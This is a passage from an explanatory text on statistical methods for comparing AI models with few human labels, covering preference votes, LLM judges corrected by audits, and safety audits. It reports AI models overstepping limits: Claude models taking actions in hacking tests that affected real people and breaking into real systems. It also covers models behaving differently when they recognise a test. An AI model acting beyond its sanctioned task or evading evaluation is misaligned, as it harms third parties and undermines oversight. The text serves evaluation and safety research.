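Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, instead compare each remaining model with randomly chosen opponents and stop testing it once it is clear whether to keep it. They keep every model that no single rival beats on all topics, such as code and maths. On recorded votes from three arenas, equal sampling with a Bradley-Terry fit took between 1.2 and 18 times as many comparisons as their method. Both methods were designed to find the right set 95% of the time but always found it, so the stopping thresholds are probably stricter than a small audit needs. In simulations where all the weaker models were equally hard to rule out, stopping early for some of them saved almost no comparisons.

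### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the candidates have a single order. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, the model implies that X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y, and at least as often as Y beats Z. Real preferences can break this rule.

A circle can arise even if every judge is consistent, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains with Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a third of the doctors rank the models X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. No set of strengths can reproduce these results, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models equal strength.

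Gharat and colleagues found such a circle in arena votes on image tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three. Every set of votes they examined had one model that beat all the others, so a circle among lower-ranked models did not prevent a clear choice of winner.

Many circles in small samples are noise. If three models are equally good and the team takes a majority vote for each pair, a circle appears a quarter of the time by chance. *Game Arena* (2026) reports that circles among eight models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, appeared when the analysis used fewer games and vanished in the full set of 31,472. But Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found more circularity in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce.

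Xing also shows that the fit can pick the wrong model even when there is no circle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z by 60 votes to 40, while Y beats Z by 88 to 12. X wins both of its pairings, but it wins 120 votes in total and Y wins 128. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows total votes won, so it puts Y first. More votes in the same proportions would not change this. A team that only wants the best model should check the leader's direct results against each serious rival before accepting the fitted order.

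### When the prompts change

A model's strength also depends on what people ask it. Suppose X wins 65% of comparisons with Y on messages about appointments and 40% on messages about medication. If 60% of last year's messages were about appointments, X won 55% overall. At a new clinic where only 20% are, X would win 45%, and Y would be the better choice. Y overtakes X when appointments fall below 40% of messages.

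Importance weights can correct for a change in the mix of topics if preferences within each topic stay the same. Old votes on appointments get a weight of one third and those on medication a weight of 2, so 600 old votes give roughly as much information as 360 fresh ones.

The correction also depends on sorting messages into the right groups. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) argue in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* that topic labels such as "mathematics" are too coarse because they mix simple recall with long derivations. Their method groups messages both by meaning and by which models answer them well, then fits separate Bradley-Terry strengths to each group. It improved predictions of held-out comparisons by about 18 percentage points more than human topic labels did.

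Most of that improvement seems to depend on already having one comparison for each new question. Without it, their groups beat groups based on meaning alone by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. This gives a team with a new mix of prompts a reason to collect fresh preferences on those prompts rather than sort old ones more elaborately.

### Votes for style

Judges may also respond to how a reply looks. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. It added differences in formatting, length and vocabulary to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the models' estimated strengths are adjusted for presentation.

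A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. Between two otherwise equal models, those odds mean win rates of about 53% and 54%. These rates are close to the 55% that takes 270 comparisons to detect, so a style effect could easily hide a small difference in quality. After the full adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking.

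The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven capability tests that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though none of the changes was conclusive. Good models may organise their replies well, in which case the adjustment removes part of what makes them good. Testing this would require varying the presentation while keeping the content fixed. The hospital could do this on a small scale by showing doctors some pairs of drafts as plain text.

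### How few votes decide the top place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 |
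| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked far below it, at 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence on the ranking because the fit gives them such a low probability. Removing the two votes moved the model into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

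These are worst cases, because the search picked the most damaging votes rather than random ones. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, so anyone who chose the wrong one would still have had a model almost as good. The result would matter more to a company that advertises first place, or to anyone worried about vote-rigging.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged 80 carefully written questions. The gap between its top two models may also have been larger, and they find that larger gaps make a ranking harder to overturn. In an audit with only two models, the check needs no special method. If X beats Y by 39 to 26, putting Y ahead would require removing 14 of X's wins.

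### Preferences or right-and-wrong scores

A preference gives more information than a right-or-wrong score when most outputs are acceptable but some are better than others. Suppose doctors would accept 95% of X's drafts and 94% of Y's, and for 5% of messages they would accept only one of the two drafts. Choosing between the models on acceptability takes about 1,350 messages, as it did for classifiers with the same gap and discordance rate. If doctors also prefer X's draft 60% of the time, 65 decisive comparisons are enough.

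However, those 65 comparisons show which model doctors prefer, which may not be the one that writes fewer unacceptable drafts. Scoring also needs fewer labels when one reference answer can be used to mark every candidate. With ten candidates, scoring then needs one label per example, while comparing every pair needs 45.

### Why a high win rate does not show that a model is safe

A vote records which reply is better but not by how much, so a disastrous reply counts against a model no more than a slightly clumsy one. Suppose model X wins 60% of comparisons until a fault makes one in 200 of its replies dangerous. Even if X loses every comparison that includes a dangerous reply, its win rate falls only to 59.7%, though it would write about 50 dangerous replies over 10,000 messages.

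Levtsov and Ustalov made copies of six text-writing methods and added long strings of random characters to 5% of each copy's outputs. One method's spoiled copy ranked six places below the original by edit distance, which counts how many characters differ from the right answer, but only two places below by pairwise comparison. They consider this tolerance partly a strength, because it helps identify good models that occasionally fail badly. However, a safety team may mainly need to know about those failures.

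Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent draft contains a wrong dose. Both kinds produce votes close to 50–50, but the hidden flaws can be the most serious. If careful doctors would prefer X 70% of the time, but the log odds of hurried doctors preferring it are only a tenth as large, X's win rate among hurried doctors is 52%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from about 15 to about 1,500. Giving doctors more time or better tools for checking doses would probably be cheaper than collecting that many votes.

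A win rate is also relative, so a model can beat every other model and still write dangerous drafts. The team can get some absolute evidence from the same reading time by also asking the doctor whether either draft in each pair would be unsafe to send.

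## Automatic judges checked by a few human labels

The hospital's doctors can read a few dozen drafts in an afternoon. A language model can score every draft at little cost, but some of its scores will be wrong. A model whose scores replace a doctor's is a proxy judge. The hospital can have the proxy judge score every draft and the doctors check a random sample of its scores.

### How a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking

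Suppose a language model labels the X-rays instead of the expert. It labels 80% of them correctly, and these are exactly the ones that classifiers A and B both get right. On the other 20%, a classifier earns a point only if it repeats the language model's mistake, so a right answer is marked wrong. A repeats the mistake on 10% of all X-rays and B on 15%, so A scores 90%, B scores 95%, and the team picks B.

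Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge always reverses the order of yes/no classifiers that are right wherever the judge is right and on some other examples too. They also show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking is certain to be right only for models more than 30 points apart.

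Collecting more scores from the same judge doesn't solve this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves it with an example in which the judge passes half of each of two systems' outputs. Suppose experts would give the first system's outputs 1.0 when the judge passes them and 0.2 when it fails them, an average of 0.6. They would give the second system's outputs 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.4. If the expert scores were swapped between the systems, the judge's scores would look exactly the same, but the second system would be better. Any rule that uses only the judge's scores must pick the worse system at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited data.

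A team could try to correct the judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps when length is unrelated to quality and hurts when it is related. On one set of machine-written summaries, length had a 0.79 correlation with the human scores, and correcting for it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The team needs some human labels to tell whether length is related to quality in its own data.

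### Adding the audited errors back

The usual correction starts with the judge's average score and adds an estimate of its average error. Let Fᵢ be the judge's score for output i, Yᵢ the doctor's score, and πᵢ the chance that a doctor audits the output. Rᵢ is 1 if a doctor does audit it and 0 otherwise. For N outputs from one candidate,

estimated quality = (1/N) Σ [Fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Fᵢ)].

Dividing by πᵢ corrects for uneven auditing, as the weights do in active testing. Rᵢ/πᵢ is 1 on average, so the judge's score cancels and the doctor's score remains. This makes the estimate right on average, however bad the judge is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

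Suppose models X and Y each write five drafts, and a score of 1 means a draft is acceptable. The doctors check every draft that the judge rejects, and toss a coin to decide whether to check each draft that it passes.

| Draft | Judge's score | Chance of an audit | Doctor's score, if audited | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| X3 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
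| X4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y1 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Y2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y3 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Y4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Y5 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 |

On the judge's scores alone, Y leads by 100% to 60%. On the corrected scores, X leads by 80% to 60%. Y4 gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1. A single draft can score below zero because its correction also accounts for errors the coin toss missed. If Y5 is one of those errors, the extra point taken off for Y4 makes up for the undeserved point that Y5 keeps.

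With so few drafts, the correction is also very noisy. If Y4 and Y5 are Y's only bad drafts, a quarter of audits will check neither of them. Y then scores 100% and the team picks it. Another quarter will check both and give Y 20%. Y's average score over all audits is the correct 60%.

As in active testing, a plain average of the human scores would be wrong. With many drafts like X's, it would give 71% instead of 80%. Ao and colleagues prove that no number of audits removes this kind of error. The team therefore has to record each output's chance of being audited.

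### How many human labels a judge saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the doctors'. The correction is a control variate, like those in active testing, and works best when the team first multiplies the judge's scores by a factor that reflects how informative they are. If the judge scores N outputs and doctors audit a random n of them, the variance of the estimate is then about

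σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N],

where σ² is the variance of the doctors' scores. Without a judge it is σ²/n. When N is very large the second term disappears, so the judge saves a share ρ² of the human labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this variance to plan an audit. To match the precision of n\* human labels without a judge, a team needs

n = (1 − ρ²)/(1/n\* − ρ²/N).

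With ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human labels give as precise an estimate as 200 human labels without the judge. With 400 judged outputs, the same precision takes 93 human labels. It can't take fewer than 200 × 0.3 = 60, however many outputs the judge scores.

The same formula applies to a choice between two models if the scores are verdicts on which draft is better. When doctors prefer X's draft 60% of the time, picking X with 95% reliability takes 65 decisive comparisons. The table shows how a judge changes that number, assuming it has compared very many pairs and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

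| How often the judge agrees with the doctors | Share of labels saved | Doctors' comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 62 |
| 70% | 15% | 55 |
| 80% | 35% | 42 |
| 85% | 48% | 34 |
| 90% | 63% | 24 |
| 95% | 80% | 13 |

Agreement of 70% saves only ten comparisons. At 60% agreement, applying the correction at full strength would raise the number needed from 65 to about 107.

The team also has to estimate how good its judge is, which Kim's formula represents as ρ² and takes from a pilot study. If a pilot study with 30 labels gives a ρ² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85. In the example with 2,000 judged outputs, the team would then need between 34 and 112 labels. A team with only a few dozen labels should probably plan for a judge somewhat worse than its pilot study indicates.

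Kim also considers two equal groups of outputs, where the judge has a ρ² of 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Auditing 33 of the 500 outputs in the first group and 61 of the 500 in the second matches 200 ordinary labels. Auditing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so using different rates saves only about 7.

### Why a judge no better than the candidate saves at most half

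Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half. In that case, no unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with a random sample of human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Classifier A, which makes ten mistakes per 100 X-rays, shows why. Suppose the judge also mislabels ten. At best, it correctly labels all ten X-rays that A got wrong. Its errors then fall on X-rays that A got right, so only half of the 20 apparent mistakes are real. The judge then saves 44% of the labels needed to measure A's accuracy, compared with 39% if its errors are independent of A's. If the judge is a copy of A, it never finds a mistake and saves nothing. In the best case, the saving approaches the 50% limit as both A and the judge become nearly perfect.

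In practice the savings were usually smaller. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, judges saved more than half of the labels only when they were much stronger than the model under test. When GPT-4 compared chatbot replies on MT-Bench, it saved close to half of the labels for some models but never more than half. That fits the table above, because such judges agree with experts about 85% of the time. These models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses and will still apply whenever the candidates are as good as the best available judge.

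Larger savings are possible when the judge is better than the candidate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit on savings rises from 50% to 75%. Kim gets a saving of two thirds by assuming a ρ² of 0.7, which the proof shows is impossible for a judge no better than the candidate. A judge may also do well where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a long calculation.

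Labelling only the X-rays on which A and B disagree reduces the number of labels needed from 160 to 23. A judge that is right on 90% of these disputed X-rays could reduce it to about nine. But a judge that is right on 90% of all X-rays may do much worse on the disputed ones, which tend to be hard. If it is right on only two thirds of them, it saves about two of the 23 labels.

### PP-LUCB

Ao and colleagues turn the corrected estimate into a method for best-arm identification, which they call PP-LUCB. It repeats four steps:

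1. Find the leader, which has the highest corrected score, and the challenger, which is the rival with the highest upper limit on its score.
2. Run both on new cases and have the judge score the outputs.
3. Send each output to a human with a known probability. This is higher where the judge's errors have varied more, and never falls below a fixed minimum.
4. Update the scores and their confidence sequences. Stop when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

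The chance of a wrong pick stays below the chosen level whatever the judge's biases. The minimum audit rate is essential because without it the judge could be wrong about a whole group of outputs that no human ever checks. In simulations, directing audits to the outputs where the judge was least reliable roughly halved the total cost compared with auditing at a constant rate.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues tested PP-LUCB on customer-support tickets. Three combinations of a language model and a prompt assigned each ticket one of five priority levels. PP-LUCB picked the best combination in all 40 trials while auditing 10% of the outputs. The paper describes this as a 90% reduction in audit cost compared with having a human check every output. This result doesn't contradict the 50% limit, which compares using a judge and a random sample of human labels with using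 a random sample alone.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because all three combinations were about equally accurate and the score penalized long answers. The winner was the one that wrote the shortest answers, so counting words would have identified it without any audits. On MT-Bench, where the top models were close, PP-LUCB found the best of six in only 32% of trials.

The guarantee seems to have contributed little to the 40 correct picks. Each trial allowed at most 200 evaluations. With the paper's formula and a minimum audit rate of 10%, the range around a score after 100 evaluations would be about ±4.7, for a judge that scores from 0 to 1. Separating the top two would take more than 300,000 outputs from each. The trials must therefore have used narrower ranges or returned the leader when the evaluations ran out. In a simulation in the November version, none of the 1,000 runs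 had stopped by round 2,000.

That version also has a result that is more useful when few labels are available. Four systems sorted 385 banking questions by what the customer wanted, and one human label per question could score all four. The systems all agreed on 338 of the questions, so labelling those couldn't affect the choice between them. To find a system within one point of the best with 95% confidence, the team needed an average of 222 labels with random sampling and 28 when they labelled only disagreements. Using the systems' predictions and confidence to choose among the disagreements reduced this only slightly further, to 24.

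### When every judge makes the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several judges helps. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating an average human label, such as the share of comparisons that X wins. The method's guarantee does not require the judges to be unbiased, well calibrated or independent.

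The method starts by auditing items at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then learns to predict the human label from the judges' outputs, and audits more often where that label is harder to predict. The predictions and audit chances can use only earlier results, and every item must have some chance of being audited. Under these rules, the errors found in audits correct the judges' average on any data, and the team can stop at any time because of a betting argument like those used for e-processes.

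If all the judges pass the same kind of dangerous draft, the guarantee still holds, but the audit can take much longer. The method may predict that humans would pass those drafts too, and check them only at the minimum rate. With a minimum of 2%, it would check one in 50 of them and count each error it found as 50.

On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow its range to ten percentage points, and the best rival needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width takes at most about 385 random labels if the team fixes the number in advance, so many of the labels are needed only because the team can stop at any time. A range of ten points would also be too wide to separate a model that wins 52% of comparisons from one that wins 48%.

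### Corrections that do not carry over to a new model

A correction learned by auditing a judge on one model can fail on the next candidate, even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good drafts and rejects 80% of bad ones. If 60% of the older model's drafts are good, the judge passes 62% overall, which is two points too many. If 90% of the new model's drafts are good, it passes 83%, which is seven points too few. Subtracting the two points measured on the older model would lower the new model's estimate to 81%, nine points below the true rate.

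This particular problem has a simple remedy. If s is the share of good outputs that the judge passes and t is the share of bad ones that it rejects, then

true success rate = (share passed + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

This gives the right answer for both models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows it can be more precise than human labels alone. The advantage is largest when about half the outputs are good. But the formula requires s and t to be the same for every candidate.

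*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, accepted for a conference in February 2027) studies what happens when they are not. It considers agents, which work through a task in many steps, and judges that read the record of those steps. It cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

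Suppose a team measured s = 0.9 and t = 0.8 on an agent that works in short runs and succeeds 60% of the time. A new agent succeeds 70% of the time but its runs are longer, and the judge passes only 60% of the successful ones. It still passes 20% of the failed ones, so it passes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% of all the new agent's runs. The formula gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 40%, so the better agent appears to be 20 points behind.

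Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in this way. Using a single correction for all four gave the wrong estimated order in all 250 repetitions, and the largest average error was 24.5 points. Using fresh random audits of each agent's runs kept the largest average error below 0.3 points. They have not yet tested this on real agents with live judges.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may reduce accuracy. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on long runs, a majority of three independent verdicts is right 35% of the time.

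A more detailed correction lets the judge's error rates vary with the length and type of run, but it needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds. With 600 old labels, only 21% of the new runs were of a kind with enough labels to correct the judge, and the typical error was 19 points. With 4,800 old labels, the typical error was still about eight points. Randomly auditing 12% of the new runs reduced it to two points.

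The same problem arises when the data change, even if the candidates don't. Suppose the judge overrates Y's drafts by 12 points on messages about medication and is otherwise accurate. Last year, 40% of messages were about medication, so the judge overrated Y by 4.8 points overall. At a new clinic, the share is 80%, so the judge overrates Y by 9.6 points. If the judge's scores at the new clinic put Y seven points ahead of X, subtracting last year's 4.8 points leaves Y ahead by 2.2, although X is really ahead by 2.6.

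Importance weights can fix this if the judge's errors on each topic stay the same, but they can't help with a kind of message that the old audits never covered. They also fail if the judge's errors on a topic differ for the new candidate, which is a real risk because language models tend to rate their own outputs above other models' outputs.

The team can still use the old audits to adjust the judge's scores before auditing the new candidate. A good adjustment will reduce the number of fresh labels needed. The random audit will correct the error on average even if the adjustment is bad.

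## What a small safety audit can show

Suppose the hospital's main concern about its drafting models is dangerous advice, such as a wrong dose. Model X writes a dangerous draft for 1% of messages and model Y for 0.1%. Over 10,000 messages, X would write about 100 dangerous drafts and Y about 10, so the choice matters. Yet a doctor who reads 100 drafts from each model will often find no dangerous drafts from either.

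### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = −3.0.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A hundred drafts with no failures therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

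| Trials per model | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance that X is clean | Chance that Y is clean | Chance that both are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% | 72% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% | almost 0% |

When each model gets 100 trials, Y has fewer failures in 60% of audits, X has fewer in 4%, and they tie in the rest. By the formula for random samples, picking Y 95% of the time takes about 365 messages. If both failure rates were ten times lower, it would take about 3,700 messages.

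The labels run out before the audit finds enough failures, because dangerous drafts are rare. X produces ten times as many as Y, so a handful would be enough to choose between them. But only about 1.1% of messages lead to a dangerous draft from exactly one model, whereas exactly one of classifiers A and B is right on 15% of X-rays. Labelling only the disagreements doesn't help here, because a doctor has to read the drafts to find out which are dangerous.

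Showing that a model meets a required failure rate is harder still. Suppose the hospital requires a rate below 1% and accepts a model only if it produces 300 drafts without a failure. A model that fails 0.5% of the time meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of passing. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of drafts, so the hospital would then need about 470 drafts in all. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, doctors would have to read about 1,950 drafts and allow up to 12 failures.

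Separate guarantees for several groups need even more labels. The audit that Han and colleagues propose for sets of plausible answers needs a minimum number of labels per class, calculated in the same way as the 3/n bound. If each set must include the right answer 95% of the time and the audit has a 5% error rate overall, the minimum is 72 labels for one class, or 117 per class for ten classes. Random sampling takes about 11,700 labels to collect 117 examples of a class that makes up 1% of the data.

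### Sampling where harm is likely

The hospital can find failures much faster if it knows where they tend to occur. Suppose 5% of messages ask about doses. X writes a dangerous draft for 20% of these and Y for 2%, and neither fails on other messages. The overall rates are still 1% and 0.1%, but about 15 dose messages are enough to pick Y 95% of the time, compared with 365 random ones.

To convert the result back to a rate in use, the hospital needs the share of risky messages and the failure rate on everything else:

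rate in use = (risky share × risky failure rate) + (other share × other failure rate).

If 5% of the hospital's messages are about doses, and X fails on 20 of 100 dose messages and never on others, its estimated failure rate across all messages is 5% × 20%, or 1%. At a clinic where 15% of messages are about doses, it would be 3%. The 100 dose messages must be a random sample of those the hospital receives. If a doctor picked the most confusing ones, 20% would be too high an estimate of how often X fails on dose messages.

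The failure rate on ordinary messages usually limits what the hospital can prove. If doctors read 100 ordinary drafts from Y and find none dangerous, up to 3% of ordinary drafts could still be dangerous. Checking more dose messages won't bring the bound on Y's overall rate much below 3%. Sampling risky messages is therefore good for finding failures and comparing models, but poor for certifying a low overall rate. A proxy judge has a similar limit, because the failures it misses are among the many drafts it passes, and the 3/n bound applies to those drafts too.

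A team that doesn't know which inputs are risky can try to predict them. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model on a small labelled sample of target data to predict where the first model will fail. A team could use such predictions to set each input's chance of being selected for labelling, as in active testing.

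Nobody knows what share of real use resembles hostile prompts or specially built test environments, so failure rates measured on them can't be converted into rates for real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The usual 95% range for that rate is about 11% to 35%, but it applies only to runs set up in the same way. The test was still very informative about whether the failure existed, since at the observed rate even ten such runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing it.

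### Three questions for the same labels

A safety team may want to know which model is safer on average, whether a model meets a threshold, or whether any serious failure exists. Suppose doctors read 300 drafts from each model and find three dangerous ones from X and none from Y, a typical result for these failure rates.

Y is the obvious choice for the safer model, but the audit doesn't prove that it is safer. If the two were equally safe, all three failures would still come from X 12.5% of the time. The upper bound on Y's failure rate is just under 1%, so Y meets a 1% threshold. X doesn't, because its upper bound is about 2.6%. The audit proves that X can write dangerous drafts but doesn't rule them out for Y, which had no failures but would write about ten dangerous drafts in 10,000.

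To find out whether a failure exists, searching the right place can matter more than searching widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the models might have had internet access, found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

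Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is not a useful failure rate. The first scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts, so the model had little or no opportunity to fail in this way in most of them. All four incidents came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

### When the best average hides the worst group

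The ranking of candidate models can also change when a team compares their accuracy on their weakest groups instead of their average accuracy. Only 10% of the hospital's old X-rays came from portable machines. B is slightly more accurate on the old X-rays overall, but on the portable images A is 88% accurate and B is 76% accurate. Portable machines are used for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, as the sickest often are, so a hospital that mainly cares about those patients should choose A even if most of its X-rays come from fixed machines.

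Comparing A and B on portable images takes about 35 labels, because the gap there is 12 points. If the hospital labelled old X-rays at random, it would need to label about 350 to get 35 portable ones. Naming the important groups before sampling therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 90% in this case.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that extracted facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. A rival model that agreed with the experts 86% of the time in every category would have a lower average, but its agreement in the worst category would be 28 percentage points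 higher.

The lowest score in a small audit tends to be too low, for the same reason that a winner's score tends to be too high. If the true agreement were 88% in all 28 categories, the lowest measured score would still average about 80% with 81 notes, and about 72% with only 20. A score of 58% is too low to be explained by chance, but this system's 79% for mental health needs could easily occur by chance if it were the only low score. A team that compares candidates by their worst groups should therefore check those groups with fresh labels.

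### An audit that hunts for failures

Zhou and colleagues developed a method for auditors who don't know the worst group beforehand and choose each example in light of earlier results. Such a sample can't show the model's average failure rate, because the auditor has deliberately looked for trouble. It can provide evidence against one of two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Every group that makes up at least a set share of the data, such as 5%, has a success rate at or above a threshold.
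- The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will succeed. By the end of a set budget of m labels, the auditor will have settled on groups where the success rate is below the threshold.

The audit has found a failure if there is strong evidence against the model's hypothesis, and the model has passed this audit if there is strong evidence against the auditor's. The method measures the evidence against each hypothesis with an e-process, so the auditor can change direction or stop at any time.

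Suppose the threshold is 85%. A bettor who thinks the success rate in the chosen group is only 70% doubles their money on each failure, because a failure is twice as likely at 70% as at 85% (0.30/0.15). They lose about 18% of their money on each success. As with the earlier bets, they need to turn one dollar into 20. This takes about 13 labels if the model is right half the time in that group, or five if the first five are all failures.

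Passing a model takes longer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has a useful chance of doing so before the auditor has used the full budget of m labels. Suppose two audits have identical results up to some earlier point. In the first, the auditor goes on finding only groups on which the model works well. In the second, the next label reveals a failure. A test that uses only the results so far must treat both audits the same way, so if it wrongly passes the second at most 5% of the time, it can pass the first at most 5% of the time too.

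Suppose m is 40, as in the main experiments. A second bettor can start at the 40th label, betting that the true success rate is 95%. Each success adds about 12% to their money, and each failure takes away two thirds of it. Even without a failure, reaching 20 dollars takes 27 successes, so the model can't pass before the 66th label.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated a model by assigning each question a probability of being answered correctly, keeping biology and physics at or above the 85% threshold and lowering chemistry by different amounts. In the worst case, the simulated model was right on only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions. An automatic auditor used the text of each question to predict where the model would fail, labelled a question from the weakest area, and updated its predictions.

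This adaptive auditor found the failures much more often than audits with sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor given the failure's location did best, and could reach a conclusion in 15 to 25 labels. When no failure existed, none of the methods reported one. But these failures were easier to find than those in many safety audits, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions.

On the clinical notes, the threshold was 83%, below the system's 88% average but above its score in 11 of the 28 categories. The auditor began with 20 random examples and could use up to 400. It was not given the categories' scores, but it learned to label the weak ones more often. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was chosen was −0.84. Again, an auditor that was given the weak categories needed the fewest labels.

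### What a weak auditor's pass is worth

A pass shows that one search strategy failed to find a problem. An auditor that asked only physics questions would eventually pass a model that fails at chemistry, even with correct statistics. In the GPQA tests, the audits with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a failure. On the clinical notes, an auditor that sampled every category equally would measure an 88% success rate and eventually pass the system, even though the system was wrong about 42% of the time in its worst category.

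Zhou and colleagues prove that a model that passes an audit has no failure mode, provided the auditor has an unlimited budget and would eventually find any failure mode that existed. No small audit has an unlimited budget, so the proof doesn't cover one. Good auditors take longer to pass a sound model because they keep testing its weakest areas, so a quick pass may mean the search was poor. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, the result applies only to the mix of cases the auditor can think of.

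The definition of a failure also limits what a pass can show. An audit with a 5% minimum group size and an 85% threshold isn't designed to find a fault that affects 1% of messages. It also wouldn't fail a model that gives dangerous advice in one draft out of 100, spread evenly over all topics.

The method can use a stricter threshold, but a model then needs many more safe drafts to pass. Suppose the hospital requires 99.9% of drafts to be safe in every group, and a bettor thinks one group has a 10% failure rate. A failure multiplies their money by 100, so a single failure among the first 16 drafts is enough to fail the model. Passing the model takes much longer because each safe draft can multiply the other bettor's money by at most 1/0.999, so reaching 20 dollars takes at least 2,995 safe drafts. This is the same 3/n bound as before, and choosing the examples cleverly doesn't avoid it.

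### Models that behave differently when they suspect a test

Importance weights assume that a model responds to the same kind of input in the same way during an audit and in use. This may not hold for models that can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests which indicate that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

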